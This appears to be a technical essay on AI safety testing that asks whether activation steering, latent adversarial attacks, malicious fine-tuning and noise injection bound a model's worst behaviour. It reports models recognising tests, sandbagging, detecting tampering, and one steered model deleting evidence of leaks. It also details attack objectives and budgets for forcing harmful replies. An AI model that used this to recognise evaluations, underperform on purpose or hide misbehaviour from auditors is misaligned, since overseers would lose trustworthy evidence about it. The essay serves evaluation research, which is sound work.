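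The rest of the table is less favourable to the argument. On the other five models, steering succeeded at least 98% of the time and the prompt-side attack between 77% and almost 100%. Counting the untrained Llama-3-8B, both attacks succeeded on six of the seven models. But steering broke all seven, so a developer could not have predicted from its success alone which model would resist the prompt.

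The LAT row also doesn't contradict the conservative reading of a tampering test, because this model did not withstand the stronger attack. A counterexample would be a model that resists steering but fails on a prompt. Mishra and colleagues also allow for this possibility, since a prompt can work in a way that doesn't resemble steering.

### Any output from some input

One result seems to support the opposite conclusion. Jiang and Haghtalab (2025), in *On Surjectivity of Neural Networks*, prove that many modern networks, including GPT-style transformers, are surjective, meaning that for any output vector, some input produces it.

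Their proof relies on the way transformers normalise the residual stream before each layer reads it. Such a layer computes

g(x) = x + f(LN(x))

where LN rescales x to a roughly fixed length and f is the layer's own computation. Because LN(x) is never very long, f(LN(x)) never exceeds some maximum length M. Now pick any target y and define F(x) = y − f(LN(x)). The length of F(x) is at most ‖y‖ + M, so F maps a ball of that radius into itself. Brouwer's fixed-point theorem then guarantees a point x* that F leaves where it is. For that point x* = y − f(LN(x*)), and so g(x*) = y. Stacking surjective layers gives a surjective network.

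The "input" here is a list of arbitrary vectors, one per position, which need not be token embeddings. Jiang and Haghtalab state that their theorems therefore don't directly apply to attacks through prompts.

An example with a single variable shows how both results can hold. The function x + sin x takes every real value if x can be any real number, and x ≈ 0.251 gives 0.5. If x has to be a whole number, the outputs nearest to 0.5 are 0 and about 1.84, and almost every other value also cannot be reached. Jiang and Haghtalab's result corresponds to the first case, where x varies continuously, and Mishra and colleagues' result corresponds to the second, where x is restricted to the scattered points that text allows.

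Even continuous inputs cannot produce every pair of outputs once the model has to continue from its own output. Jiang and Haghtalab consider a transformer that feeds its first output vector back in as the next input. Each layer can change the vector at a position only by a bounded amount, so the second output must lie within a fixed distance of the first.

An input that exists may also be hard to find. Jiang and Haghtalab searched for inputs that would make GPT-2 produce 45 chosen sentences, some from newspaper articles written years after its training and others made of random words. They succeeded every time, but the search set one input vector for each word and needed the whole sentence in advance. An attacker who already has the harmful text learns nothing new this way. Mishra and colleagues tried a more limited search, putting up to 15 freely chosen vectors in front of an ordinary request,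 and could not reproduce the steered replies.

Surjectivity matters to testers mainly because an attacker who can place any vector at any input position can drive such a transformer to any final state, whatever its safety training. Testers therefore learn nothing about a particular model when it fails under an unlimited attack like this. The test doesn't meet Christiano's first requirement, that a good model must be able to pass.

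The gap between continuous and discrete inputs is also narrower for systems that take in more than text. Jiang and Haghtalab apply their theorem to a type of robot controller whose inputs are continuous observations. An attacker targeting such a controller may know exactly which movement would do damage and need only find observations that cause it.

### Pathways that ordinary prompts leave dormant

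Interpretability researchers have met a version of this problem in activation patching, where they copy part of a model's internal state from one run into another. If the output changes, they conclude that the copied part carries the relevant information. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) shows how this conclusion can be wrong.

Suppose a model's internal state has two coordinates. The first differs between inputs A and B but doesn't affect the output, and the second would change the output but is zero for both inputs. The state is (1, 0) for A and (−1, 0) for B. A researcher copies A's value into B's state along the diagonal direction (1, 1)/√2. The two states differ by √2 along this direction, so the patch adds (1, 1) to B's state and produces (0, 1). The second coordinate now changes the output, although it was zero in both original runs. The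 researcher would wrongly conclude that the model uses the diagonal direction to tell A from B.

Makelov and colleagues found such a direction in a real model, in a layer that contributed almost nothing to the task they studied. They think patches to the residual stream, where testers usually steer, are less prone to the problem.

Searching for a large effect makes internal tampering an even worse guide to what prompts can do. *Whose Effect Is It?* (Tanyel and Ayvaz, 2026) compares learned patches with copying the entire state, which can transfer only what the network itself computed. In one small model, a single learned direction just before the output moved the answer three times as far as switching to the other input did. The effects of perpendicular parts of the state roughly add up to the effect of the whole, so the rest of the state must have been pulling the answer back by about twice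 the whole effect. Most of the excess disappeared when Tanyel and Ayvaz trained such directions to match the whole state's effect instead of maximising their own. An algorithm that attacks activations also searches for the largest effect it can get, so it should exaggerate effects in the same way.

Pushing a model's internal representations outside their natural range is not always a problem. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025) show in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* that common interventions do this routinely. They call the change harmless if it does not affect later layers and pernicious if it activates a hidden pathway, but they leave open how to tell which has happened.

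Liu and Chen (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, tested several ways to detect when an intervention succeeds through the wrong mechanism. They planted hidden pathways in four language models with 124 million to 7 billion parameters. The pathways stayed inactive on every benchmark prompt, and Liu and Chen switched them off to see which successful interventions had depended on them. Distance from natural states was a poor guide. On a pronoun task, two standard distance measures ranked a success that used a planted pathway as further from natural states than a genuine success only 21% to 46% of the time, which is worse than chance. The large distances that Mishra and colleagues measured are therefore weak evidence that steering works by a mechanism prompts could never activate.

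A test later in the network did better. Liu and Chen reran the model, keeping each later neuron within its range in natural runs that gave the same answer, and measured how much of the preference for that answer disappeared. When a pathway had pushed individual neurons out of range, this test ranked the two kinds of success correctly 82% to 100% of the time. When every neuron stayed in range and only the combination was unusual, accuracy in the three larger models fell to between 39% and 70%.

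In models without planted pathways, standard interventions relied on out-of-range neurons in at most 0.8% of their successes. These interventions included adding a difference between class averages, a close relative of steering, at up to five times its natural size. This counts against the idea that steering usually works by unnatural means, although the test used simple grammar and pronoun tasks and would have missed nearly all unusual combinations. Optimised directions were less trustworthy, because when easily detected planted pathways were available, 81% to 100% of these directions' successes on the pronoun task went through them. Failures found only with an optimised perturbation therefore deserve more suspicion than failures produced by a plain difference of averages.

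For a safety tester, though, a dormant pathway is not necessarily an illusion, because a backdoor is also a pathway that normal inputs never use. Testers attack activations in order to find backdoors, whereas someone studying how a model normally works is right to discard such pathways. Liu and Chen set their pathways to stay inactive on the benchmark prompts and did not check whether some other prompt could activate them.

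### What would settle the dispute

The share of steering failures that some prompt can also cause is unknown, but researchers could measure it exactly in a small enough model. With a vocabulary of 100 tokens and prompts of at most four tokens, there are 101,010,100 prompts, and a computer can run a tiny network on all of them. Researchers could then attack the network's activations with various budgets and check each failure against the full set of prompt results. This would give the exact rates of false alarms and missed failures, and repeating it on larger models would show how those rates change with size. The fewer steering failures that have a matching prompt, the stronger the case for discounting such failures.

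Nobody can make the complete list for a large model. Researchers could plant failures with known triggers to measure how many real failures an attack misses. Identifying false alarms is harder, because failing to find a prompt doesn't prove that none exists. Liu and Chen's test could help by showing whether a steered failure depends on neurons working outside their normal range, but it needs natural runs in which the model gives the same kind of answer. The LAT-trained Llama refused all 572 harmful requests, with and without the prompt-side attack, so there were no natural runs of harmful compliance to compare with.

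## The case for treating tampering results as evidence rather than as a bound

Developers have to decide whether to release a model long before anyone can say which of its failures under steering a prompt could also cause. Mishra and colleagues' theorem, that steering almost surely produces states no prompt can match, doesn't determine which ones. In practice, developers who steer a model use what they find as a reason to trust their other tests more or less. How much their trust should change depends on how much more likely the steering result would be if a particular worry were true than if it were false.

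Suppose, with invented numbers, that a developer sees a 20% chance that a model behaves well in tests mainly because it recognises them. The developer suppresses that recognition by steering, and misbehaviour rises. Such a rise might have an 80% chance of appearing if the worry is true and a 40% chance if it is false, since strong steering can disrupt a model in many ways. By Bayes' rule, the probability that the worry is true becomes

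0.2 × 0.8 / (0.2 × 0.8 + 0.8 × 0.4) ≈ 0.33

If the developer also steers in random directions and sees no rise, general disruption is a less likely explanation. Reducing the 40% to 10% to reflect this gives a probability of 67%. If steering against recognition had produced no rise, the probability would have dropped to about 5%. Any of these figures could reasonably change a decision about release, though they don't limit what the model might do or identify a dangerous prompt.

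### Steering a model away from "this is a test"

The best-documented use of this reasoning is in the *Claude Sonnet 4.5 System Card*, the safety report that Anthropic published with the model. One of its tests consists of 100 honeypot prompts, made-up scenarios in which the model could do something unethical without being caught. Claude Sonnet 4.5 took no misaligned action on any of them. But its responses to more than 80% of the prompts included a remark that the situation looked like a test, so the perfect score was hard to interpret.

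Anthropic looked for directions in the model's activations that represent this recognition, which the company calls evaluation awareness. It found some by subtracting the activations for contrasting statements, for example that the assistant is undergoing testing and that it is talking with a user. Others came from a sparse autoencoder, a separate network that breaks activations down into many directions, called features, that each tend to be active on a recognisable kind of text. One feature, which Anthropic labels "Fake or suspicious content", became more active on honeypot prompts during training. The researchers then steered the model away from each direction and repeated the tests.

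| Test | Unsteered: mentions a test | Unsteered: misaligned actions | Steered: misaligned actions | Older Claude Sonnet 4, unsteered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honeypots (100 prompts) | over 80% | 0% | 0% to 8–9%, depending on the direction | about 11% |
| Research sabotage (50 prompts) | 100% | 0% | up to a few percent | over 40% |
| Financial crimes | 10% | 0% | 0% | not given |

On the honeypots, steering along each direction made the model mention testing less often. Most directions either raised the rate of misaligned actions to between 1% and 5% or didn't raise it. Steering equally strongly along ten random features produced no misaligned actions, which is evidence against the explanation that any steering of that strength would have had the same effect.

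The 8% figure is the highest of several noisy results on the same 100 prompts, and the highest of such results tends to be too high. The experiment therefore doesn't show that 8% is the model's true rate of misbehaviour, hidden by the ordinary test. Nor is 8% an upper limit, because a direction that nobody tried might have had a larger effect. On the research sabotage test, "a few percent" of 50 prompts means between one run and a handful.

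The random control was also incomplete, because Anthropic gave all the features, including the random ones, the same size but didn't match the sizes of the directions it found by subtraction. One of those directions produced the most striking change Anthropic published. In the scenario, an AI assistant has been leaking its company's techniques to students, and a maintenance window lets it delete the evidence without leaving a log. Normally the model refused and said it would be open about its situation. When Anthropic suppressed the direction for "testing", the model worked through its routine tasks and then deleted the files, without any written reasoning about whether it should. Anthropic suggests that steering may have put the model into a mode in which it takes whatever actions the scenario offers, or may simply have impaired its reasoning.

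The directions may also mix test awareness with ethical behaviour, so that suppressing one suppresses the other. Anthropic can't rule this out but thinks it's unlikely, because the sentences used to find the subtracted directions don't mention good or bad conduct, and the features don't appear to encode ethics either.

A separate analysis without steering makes the result more convincing. Researchers sampled ten responses to each honeypot prompt from an earlier version of the model, which misbehaved occasionally. Among responses that didn't mention a test, the activity of the awareness features predicted, slightly better than chance, whether the model would behave well. Real prompts produced all of these internal states, so the objection about unreachable states doesn't apply. This correlation doesn't show that the features caused the behaviour, and they explained only a small part of its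 variation. Steering does show a cause, though perhaps in states that never occur naturally. The two results support each other because they have different weaknesses.

The same earlier version was also more sensitive to steering. On the honeypots, some steering directions pushed its rate of misaligned actions above that of Sonnet 4, which never happened with the final version. Anthropic concludes that test awareness probably accounts for some of the improvement during training, and that the model also improved in ways that don't depend on it. The financial crimes result fits this, since the model rarely mentioned testing there and still behaved well when steered. Test awareness could improve behaviour even in a model that isn't scheming, because recognising a test might remind it of its principles.

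### What happened with later models

Anthropic improved its controls for Claude Mythos Preview by building them in the same way as the directions being tested, which it had not done for Sonnet 4.5. The model's *System Card* (2026) describes three tested directions, which represent recognising a test, being sensitive to monitoring, and behaving differently when observed. The control directions came from pairs of sentences with a similar structure and no bearing on safety, such as a train arriving at a station and a train leaving it.

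Anthropic measured the effects of steering Mythos Preview against awareness of being tested in automated audits, where another AI model plays the user, sets up a scenario and tries to draw out bad behaviour. Steering moderately increased misaligned behaviour, mostly helping people with misuse. Average deception scores rose slightly, but the grader rated no transcript above 4 out of 10, even with steering. Effects on power-seeking and self-preservation were limited. The steered model also misbehaved less than Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 did without steering. Awareness may have improved the older models' scores, so the comparison doesn't favour the new model. But the experiments used an early version of Mythos Preview, so the results apply only indirectly to the version that partners received.

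For Claude Mythos 5, Anthropic repeated this kind of steering and extended it to grader awareness, the model's recognition that something is scoring its work. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Mythos 5 reports that steering against grader awareness affected how the model communicated in coding environments, and that this awareness was lower in deployment settings than in training. The card for Claude Sonnet 5 reports that the model's internal states could largely distinguish tests from real use. Anthropic judged that the model's awareness had so far affected its behaviour only modestly, but considered the trend worth watching.

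With Claude Mythos 5.1, the emphasis moved from changing activations to reading them. The section on the model's internals in Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 relies on natural language autoencoders. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) introduced the method. One language model turns an activation into a written description, and a second uses that description to rebuild the activation. Training rewards accurate rebuilding and doesn't directly reward true descriptions, although the descriptions became more informative as training went on.

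A Claude-based investigator used this tool to look for differences between what Mythos 5.1 wrote and what its activations represented. In one audit, the model behaved well through many simulated months of supporting an emotionally dependent user. Nothing in the conversation mentioned grading, yet the descriptions of its activations included "reward-model scoring example". In other transcripts, the activations represented the environment as fake and the model still took an unauthorised action or complied with a request it should have refused. Awareness of being tested therefore accompanied both good and bad behaviour. These examples can't show how common either pattern was, because Anthropic chose transcripts that its monitoring had flagged, mostly from an early version of the model.

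Reading activations avoids the problem of unnatural states, but it can't show what the model would have done if it hadn't been aware of the test. This gap became the main criticism of the next system card. On November 9, 2026, Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) announced two versions of one model that differ only in their safeguards. Three days later, cheema (2026) objected in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* that the model's system card reports how often test awareness appears but gives little or no estimate of how it affects behaviour.

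The prevalence figure is 43% of audit transcripts, compared with 36% for Claude Opus 5.5, 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 32% for Claude Opus 5. As cheema explains, an investigator with interpretability tools reviews each transcript and a judge scores it from 1 to 10. The 43% scored 6 or higher, meaning the readings connected the model's awareness of being tested to a concrete choice it made. But the judge didn't compare that choice with what the model would have done unaware, and the score doesn't record whether awareness made the choice better or worse.

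That missing comparison matters a great deal for a safety argument. Suppose that a model misbehaves in 2% of its audits and that awareness shapes a choice in 43% of them. If awareness never changes whether the model misbehaves, an unaware model would also misbehave in 2%. If awareness prevents misbehaviour in a tenth of the affected audits, the rate for an unaware model would be 6.3%, and if it prevents misbehaviour in half of them, 23.5%. The 43% figure is compatible with all three rates, and steering, despite its faults, is one way to choose between them.

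Prompts can also change a model's awareness that it is being tested. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) measured how often Fable models cheated on a honeypot task, with and without an opening line saying that the environment was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. The line cut Fable 5.2's cheating rate from 34% to 7%, but Fable 5.1's barely changed, from 57% to 53%. The author calls the work tentative and chose this prompt change because it had looked the most revealing in earlier tests. Still, the effect is large, and nobody can dismiss it as an artefact of tampering, since it comes from ordinary text. However, this experiment added awareness rather than removing it as the steering experiments did, so it doesn't show how much awareness was already affecting the 34% rate.

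Awareness of being tested can also make behaviour worse. Gravity7's essay *The Evaluative Other* quotes researchers at Google DeepMind who found that recognising an artificial environment "doesn't reliably push a model towards better behaviour". Gemini took more unethical actions when it interpreted a scenario as a puzzle or a hacking exercise. Suppressing awareness in such a model could therefore lower its rate of misbehaviour, and a developer who treated the steered result as a worst case would underestimate how often the model misbehaves without steering.

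Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists as a limitation that test awareness may be more common than the company believes.

### Testing a version without safeguards

Anthropic also used the helpful-only version of Mythos 5.1 for automated tests of biological and chemical knowledge, because the ordinary model tends to refuse them.

A developer who relies on such a version has to check that it isn't underperforming on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. Anthropic had a grader model read 500 of these transcripts, chosen at random, and it rated none above 1 out of 10 for sandbagging. One transcript scored higher for general strangeness because the model had produced a malformed command and then gibberish. A developer can infer with 95% confidence that the grader would flag fewer than about 0.6% of such transcripts for sandbagging. But a model that sandbagged without leaving visible traces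 would also pass this check.

Helpful-only scores also make models easier to compare. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 reports that a helpful-only version ran simulated influence campaigns better than Opus 5 and slightly worse than Mythos 5.1. Without such versions, a model that refused more often might have seemed less capable than it was.

Testing a model without its safeguards does not give a conservative result for every kind of failure. The released version of Anthropic's Fable 5.1 runs with classifiers, separate programs that watch for dangerous topics and can hand a conversation over to an older model. When Anthropic repeated its audits with the classifiers on, several scores became slightly worse because the older models were less well aligned. Anthropic notes that those models would also be less useful to someone trying to do harm. Testing without classifiers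 could therefore give a cautious estimate of dangerous help while slightly understating other kinds of misbehaviour in the product people use.

### Fine-tuning a model to be as dangerous as possible

Anyone can retrain an open-weight model, so an attacker could do more than remove its refusals. Before OpenAI released its gpt-oss models in August 2025, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues tried to carry out the worst such attack themselves, as they describe in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (2025). In their method, which they call malicious fine-tuning, they train the model to be as capable as possible in a dangerous field, then compare the result with other models.

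For biology, OpenAI's researchers collected tasks related to creating biological threats and trained gpt-oss on them with web access, using reinforcement learning, which rewards successful attempts. For cybersecurity, they trained it as a coding agent on capture-the-flag challenges, in which the player breaks into a deliberately vulnerable system to find a hidden piece of text. The fine-tuned models still scored below OpenAI's o3, a closed model that was itself below OpenAI's "High" risk level in both fields. Compared with other open-weight models, gpt-oss might slightly increase the biological capabilities available, but it did not substantially advance the frontier.

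OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reports the same conclusion about the High threshold for the larger model, after the company's Safety Advisory Group reviewed the tests. It adds that on most biology evaluations, some other open-weight model already scored at or near the same level. These results contributed to OpenAI's decision to release the models.

OpenAI's fine-tuning test comes closer to a bound than any of the steering experiments. Real outsiders can carry out this attack, so it doesn't rely on states the model could never reach in practice. It also doesn't matter whether fine-tuning uncovered a dangerous skill or taught it, because an attacker could teach it too. The reasoning is that if OpenAI's researchers could not make the model reach the threshold with the company's training methods and computers, others would probably fail as well.

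But "worst-case" describes Wallace and colleagues' aim. Their result is the most dangerous model they managed to produce, and they did not prove that nobody else could produce a worse one. The assumption that outsiders will do no better was plausible in August 2025, but it gets weaker with time because training methods and data improve and downloaded weights cannot be recalled. The comparison with other open models may hold up longer, since new methods would presumably improve those models too.

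For a closed model, which outsiders can't retrain, a harmless result would be more informative about ordinary users than a dangerous one.

### Adding noise to expose deliberate underperformance

Steering and fine-tuning both require the tester to choose what to change. *Noise Injection Reveals Hidden Capabilities of Sandbagging Language Models* (Cameron Tice and colleagues, 2024) proposed a cruder test, which adds random noise to a model's weights and measures its score on multiple-choice questions. An honest model's score should fall as the noise increases, but a sandbagging model's score may rise, because the model has to find the right answer and then avoid it, and a little noise can disrupt the avoidance before it destroys the knowledge.

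Tice and colleagues saw this pattern in models they had instructed or trained to underperform. In one experiment, noise also restored the performance of Mistral Large, a model with about 120 billion parameters, in a setting where it underperformed without being instructed to.

A higher score under noise doesn't necessarily reveal hidden knowledge. On a test with four options per question, a model that knows 80% of the answers but deliberately picks a wrong one almost every time will score near zero. Noise that made it guess at random would raise its score to 25%. The original near-zero score is already suspicious because it is so far below chance, but only a rise above 25% shows how much the model was hiding. A model that doesn't improve under noise may be honest, or its underperformance may be as robust to noise as its knowledge.

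Later work was less encouraging about detecting sandbagging in general. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025), led by the UK AI Security Institute, one team trained models to underperform and another tried to identify them, but could not do so reliably from the models' behaviour or internals. Training a suspect model on a single correct demonstration of the task recovered its full performance. But the same training sometimes raised the scores of honest models too, so an increase was not proof of sandbagging. These false alarms hardly matter to a developer who only wants to know how capable a model is, because the higher score is more useful whether or not the model was sandbagging.

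### When a model detects the tampering

All of these tests assume that the model responds to the change itself and not to the fact that someone has changed it. This assumption could fail when testers steer a model against test awareness. A model that detected someone editing its activations would have excellent evidence that it was in a test, which is the belief the tester was trying to suppress.

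In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2025), Jack Lindsey of Anthropic studied whether models can detect such edits. Lindsey told Claude models that researchers might inject a thought into their activations, added a direction representing a concept on some trials, and asked whether the model noticed anything. A trial counted as a success only if the model reported the injection and named the concept before the concept had influenced its text, since otherwise it could have inferred the answer from its own writing. The best model, Claude Opus 4.1, succeeded in about 20% of trials at the best layer and strength. When Lindsey injected nothing, it never reported an injection in 100 trials. The models usually missed weak injections, and very strong ones made their output incoherent.

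Lindsey made detection easier by warning the model that an injection was possible and asking about it directly, which a normal audit doesn't do. The 20% detection rate for one 2025 model is therefore a poor guide to how often Sonnet 4.5 detected the steering when it was audited. Newer models might detect injections more often, though.

Training can raise the detection rate a lot. In *Steering Awareness* (2025), Joshua Fonseca Rivera and David Demitri Africa fine-tuned seven open models to report steering. The best model detected 95.5% of injected concepts it had not seen in training and correctly named 71.2%, with no false reports on clean inputs. Detection generalized to directions produced by other methods only when those directions resembled the ones used in training. The trained models were also easier to steer than the originals, so a model can evidently report an intervention and still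 be affected by it.

Some models partly resist steering without being trained to. *Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models* (McKenzie and colleagues, 2026) describes Llama-3.3-70B drifting off topic under steering, then stopping and restarting its answer while the steering was still on. Smaller models did this less often. The large model restarted about four times as often when told to monitor itself, and a quarter less often when 26 features that seemed to detect off-topic text were switched off. These experiments steered models toward irrelevant topics, which conflict visibly with the question. Suppressing test awareness adds nothing so conspicuous to the text, so a model might have less to react to.

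Random controls address only part of the problem. If a model behaved differently whenever it detected any edit, random directions should also change its behavior, and in Anthropic's experiments they mostly did not. But a model might detect one kind of direction more easily than another, as Rivera and Africa's did. A tester can at least check whether signs of test awareness fell during the steered runs. Sonnet 4.5 and Mythos Preview mentioned testing less often when steered, although they could have remained aware of it without mentioning it.

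If a model can detect tampering, this mainly weakens the evidence from a clean result. In the invented example at the start, a steering test that found no rise in misbehaviour lowered the developer's estimated probability that the model had the feared problem from 20% to about 5%. Suppose a model with that problem would detect the tampering half the time and behave well because of it. The same result would then lower the estimate only to about 14%. A rise in misbehaviour would still be informative, since a model that detected the test and wanted to pass it would have no reason to misbehave.

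More realistic tests avoid the difficulty because they leave the model's internals alone, so there is no tampering to detect. Kissane, MacDiarmid and Roger (2026) gave an automated auditor real system prompts, tool definitions and codebases to make its scenarios look more like ordinary use. Their score for how hard the audits were to distinguish from real deployment rose from 4.6% to 32.8%, but the rate at which models cheated on their tasks did not change significantly. This could mean that awareness of being tested had little effect on that kind of cheating, or that the audits were still too easy to recognise.

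## How an attack on activations works and how its strength is set

An attack on activations searches for the perturbation that does the most harm on a given prompt, whereas steering adds a direction the tester chose in advance. The attack's result therefore depends on how far the search may push the activations and how thorough it is. Any model will pass if the attack is weak enough and fail if it is strong enough, so a pass can reassure a developer only if safe models pass and unsafe ones fail at some strength in between.

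### The search

The attack splits the model into two functions at the chosen layer. The first, f, turns a prompt x into activations f(x), and the second, g, turns activations into probabilities for possible replies. The model normally computes g(f(x)). The attacker adds a perturbation δ to the activations, so the model computes g(f(x) + δ) instead. The length of the perturbation, ‖δ‖, may not exceed the budget ε.

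The attacker usually measures success with the loss L, which for a given reply is minus the logarithm of the probability the model assigns to it. A reply with probability 0.9 has a loss of about 0.1, and one with probability 0.001 has a loss of about 6.9.

Casper and colleagues used an untargeted attack, which tries to make the desired reply y as unlikely as possible:

maximise L(g(f(x) + δ), y) subject to ‖δ‖ ≤ ε

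The targeted attack of Sheshadri, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Latent Adversarial Training Improves Robustness to Persistent Harmful Behaviors in LLMs*, aims instead at a particular harmful reply ỹ:

minimise L(g(f(x) + δ), ỹ) subject to ‖δ‖ ≤ ε

In the jailbreak experiments, the attack pushed the model towards a harmful reply ỹ and away from its refusal y by minimising −log P(ỹ) − log(1 − P(y)). An untargeted attack can succeed just by making the model produce gibberish, since that also makes a refusal unlikely. A targeted attack avoids this, but somebody has to write the harmful reply first, so it suits harms that developers can already describe.

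Either attack can use projected gradient descent, which goes as follows:

1. Start with δ at or near zero and run g on f(x) + δ.
2. Compute the gradient of the loss with respect to δ.
3. Move δ a short step in the direction that helps the attacker most.
4. If δ is now longer than ε, shrink it back to length ε. With a budget of 6, for example, a δ of length 7.5 gets multiplied by 0.8.
5. Repeat a fixed number of times.

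Each step of the search requires a forward and a backward pass through the network. In *Efficient LLM Adversarial Training via Low-Rank Defense and Circuit-Guided Surrogates* (He, Lin and colleagues, 2026), eight steps account for about two-thirds of the computation in latent adversarial training. The paper's method reduces this computation by searching for δ on a pruned copy of the model and then applying it to the full one. That may be sensible in training, but in a test, any shortcut that weakens the search makes a passing result less informative.

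The search can also stop before it has used its budget. If each step is 0.1 long, 16 steps move δ by at most 1.6, so a budget of 6 never limits the search. A tester can check for this by running more steps, or starting from several random values of δ, and seeing whether more failures appear.

Latent adversarial training (LAT) puts this search inside an ordinary training loop. With θ for the model's weights and i for the training example, the objective is

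min over θ of Σᵢ [ max over ‖δᵢ‖ ≤ ε of L(g(f(xᵢ) + δᵢ), yᵢ) ]

The inner part of the objective is the attack, and the outer part trains the model to give the desired reply despite it. If the examples are all requests that the model should refuse, it could do well on this objective by refusing everything. Sheshadri and colleagues therefore add a second term, computed on harmless requests with no attack present. In some runs this term rewards good replies to those requests, and in others it penalises the model for predicting different words from the original model.

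### What a budget of 6 leaves open

At least two recent papers use the number 6. Assogba, Cortellazzi and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders are Capable LLM Jailbreak Mitigators*, used it when training four chat models with LAT for comparison with their own defence. Merzouk, Smyth and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Safety Alignment of Language Models via Latent Personality Traits*, used it when training models on statements about personality. In both papers, each attack ran for 16 steps and was followed by four weight updates.

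| Work | Where the attack acts | Budget |
|---|---|---|
| Casper and colleagues, text generation | layer 4 of 32 | several values, compared |
| Sheshadri and colleagues, jailbreaks | layers 8, 16, 24 and 30 | a separate limit at each layer, chosen by trial |
| Assogba and colleagues | embedding layer and layers 8, 16 and 24 | 6 |
| Merzouk and colleagues | embedding layer and layers 8, 16, 24 and 30 | 6 |

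Researchers choose these training settings because they produce a good trained model, not so that a pass would be evidence about untested prompts. Casper and colleagues concede that the size of a perturbation is hard to interpret and that it is hard to select in a principled way. Merzouk and colleagues tuned their settings on one model, Qwen3-8B, and reused them unchanged on a Llama and a Mistral model.

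The strength of an attack with a given budget also depends on other choices, such as how many layers it perturbs. Because each layer adds its output to the same residual stream, four perturbations of length 6 in the same direction would add up to a length of 24 if the layers in between didn't change them. Those layers do change them, but a budget of 6 at each of four layers still allows a much stronger attack than a budget of 6 at one layer.

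The depth of the attacked layer matters too. Assogba and colleagues list the same layers for all four of their models, including layer 24, which is three-quarters of the way through Llama-3.1-8B's 32 layers but almost at the end of Gemma 2 2B's 26. Jermyn would keep the attack out of layers that close to the output. Sheshadri and colleagues trained models to forget hazardous knowledge with a method that scrambles the activations at one layer. When they attacked two layers before that one, they had to use a smaller budget, because otherwise the attack stopped the model from forgetting at all.

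**Token positions.** Sheshadri and colleagues perturb only the prompt's positions, not the reply's, because the attacker's target reply differs from the model's. Attention carries damage from earlier positions to later ones, so repairing only the last token's state does not generally undo an attack on several tokens, as He and colleagues prove for text classifiers. The tester has to say whether a budget applies to each position separately or to the whole prompt, because in a 50-token prompt, perturbations of length 6 at every position have a combined length of 6 × √50, or about 42.

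The size of a change to the activations is usually measured by its L2 norm, the square root of the sum of squares. A tester could instead cap the change to each activation. In a residual stream of 4,096 numbers, a cap of only 0.1 on each one allows an L2 norm of up to 6.4. Jermyn's suggestion of changing a tenth of the activations by up to 5 each would allow an L2 norm of up to about 101.

Any single limit on length also treats all directions alike, though activations vary much more along some directions than others. Suppose real prompts typically differ by 10 along one direction and by 0.1 along another. A push of 6 is smaller than the typical difference along the first direction but sixty times the typical difference along the second. In one experiment, Sheshadri and colleagues tried to correct for this by rescaling the directions according to how much activations varied along them. The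 model forgot less of what it was meant to forget, but it also lost less of its general ability. Casper and colleagues tried a simpler correction, rescaling each activation separately, and saw no clear difference.

After each attack, Casper and colleagues also clip the activations to the range between the lowest and highest values in the current batch of unattacked examples. This prevents extreme individual values, but it can still allow combinations that no input can produce. In the toy network from earlier, both hidden units stay between 0 and 1 and always sum to 1 on real inputs. Clipping each unit to that range still permits the impossible state (1, 1), which sums to 2. Clipping can also exclude real states. In the earlier example of an activation that jumps to 100 when a rare trigger appears, clipping would stop the attack from imitating the jump unless the batch contained the trigger.

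### An attack that is too strong and one that is too weak

In *Scaling Laws for Adversarial Attacks on Language Model Activations*, Fort (2023) measured how much an attacker can do with no limit on the length of the change to the activations. Fort gave small language models a random string of tokens as a prompt and chose another random string as the target. The attack used 300 gradient steps to adjust the activations of the first few tokens, and it succeeded only if the model's top choice matched the target at every token.

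The longest target that the attack could force about half the time grew in proportion to the number of tokens attacked:

t = κ × a

Here a is the number of tokens whose activations the attacker controls, t is the number of output tokens dictated, and κ depends on the model. κ was about 24 for a model with 70 million parameters and about 128 for one with 1.4 billion, so an attacker who controls the activations of a single token can dictate a paragraph word for word. On the 70-million-parameter model, the attack was just as strong with up to 100 tokens between the attacked token and the output. Fort mostly attacked the activations just after the embedding layer, but reports that attacks deeper in the network worked equally well.

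When replacing tokens in the same small model, Fort had to control about eight input tokens to dictate one output token, which makes the attack on activations about 200 times as strong per token. Most of the difference arises because activations give the attacker more bits to control. Choosing one token from a vocabulary of 50,000 sets about 16 bits, whereas the 512 activations at that position hold 16 bits each, or 8,192 in all. Replacing tokens was still the more efficient attack per bit.

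The targets were random strings, so Fort's successes don't show what the models were likely to write on their own. With the same freedom, an attacker could presumably make even a model with perfect safety training write a short harmful text by encoding that text in the activations. Jiang and Haghtalab's theorem already implied that suitable input vectors exist, and Fort's experiments found them within a few hundred steps. Fort set no limit on the length of the perturbations and left such limits to future work, so the results don't show at what length the attack becomes too strong.

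Making the budget small creates the opposite problem. Suppose that safety depends on a single score, the margin, which changes linearly with the activations h:

m(h) = w · h + b

The model behaves safely when the margin m is above 0. At the tested prompt, the margin is 2 and its gradient w has length 0.5. A perturbation δ can lower the margin by at most 0.5 × ‖δ‖, which happens when δ points directly against w. In that direction, the model fails once δ reaches a length of 2 / 0.5 = 4.

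With a budget of 3, the worst margin is 2 − 1.5 = 0.5 and the model passes. With a budget of 6, it is 2 − 3 = −1 and the same model fails. If another real prompt produces a state at distance 9 from the tested one, the margin there could be anything from 2 − 4.5 = −2.5 to 2 + 4.5 = 6.5, so a model that passes at 3 could still fail on this prompt. The failure at 6 may be a false alarm, since the part of the ball where the margin is negative may contain no real state. Reaching the second prompt takes a budget of 9, and a model could pass at that budget only if its margin at the tested prompt were above 4.5.

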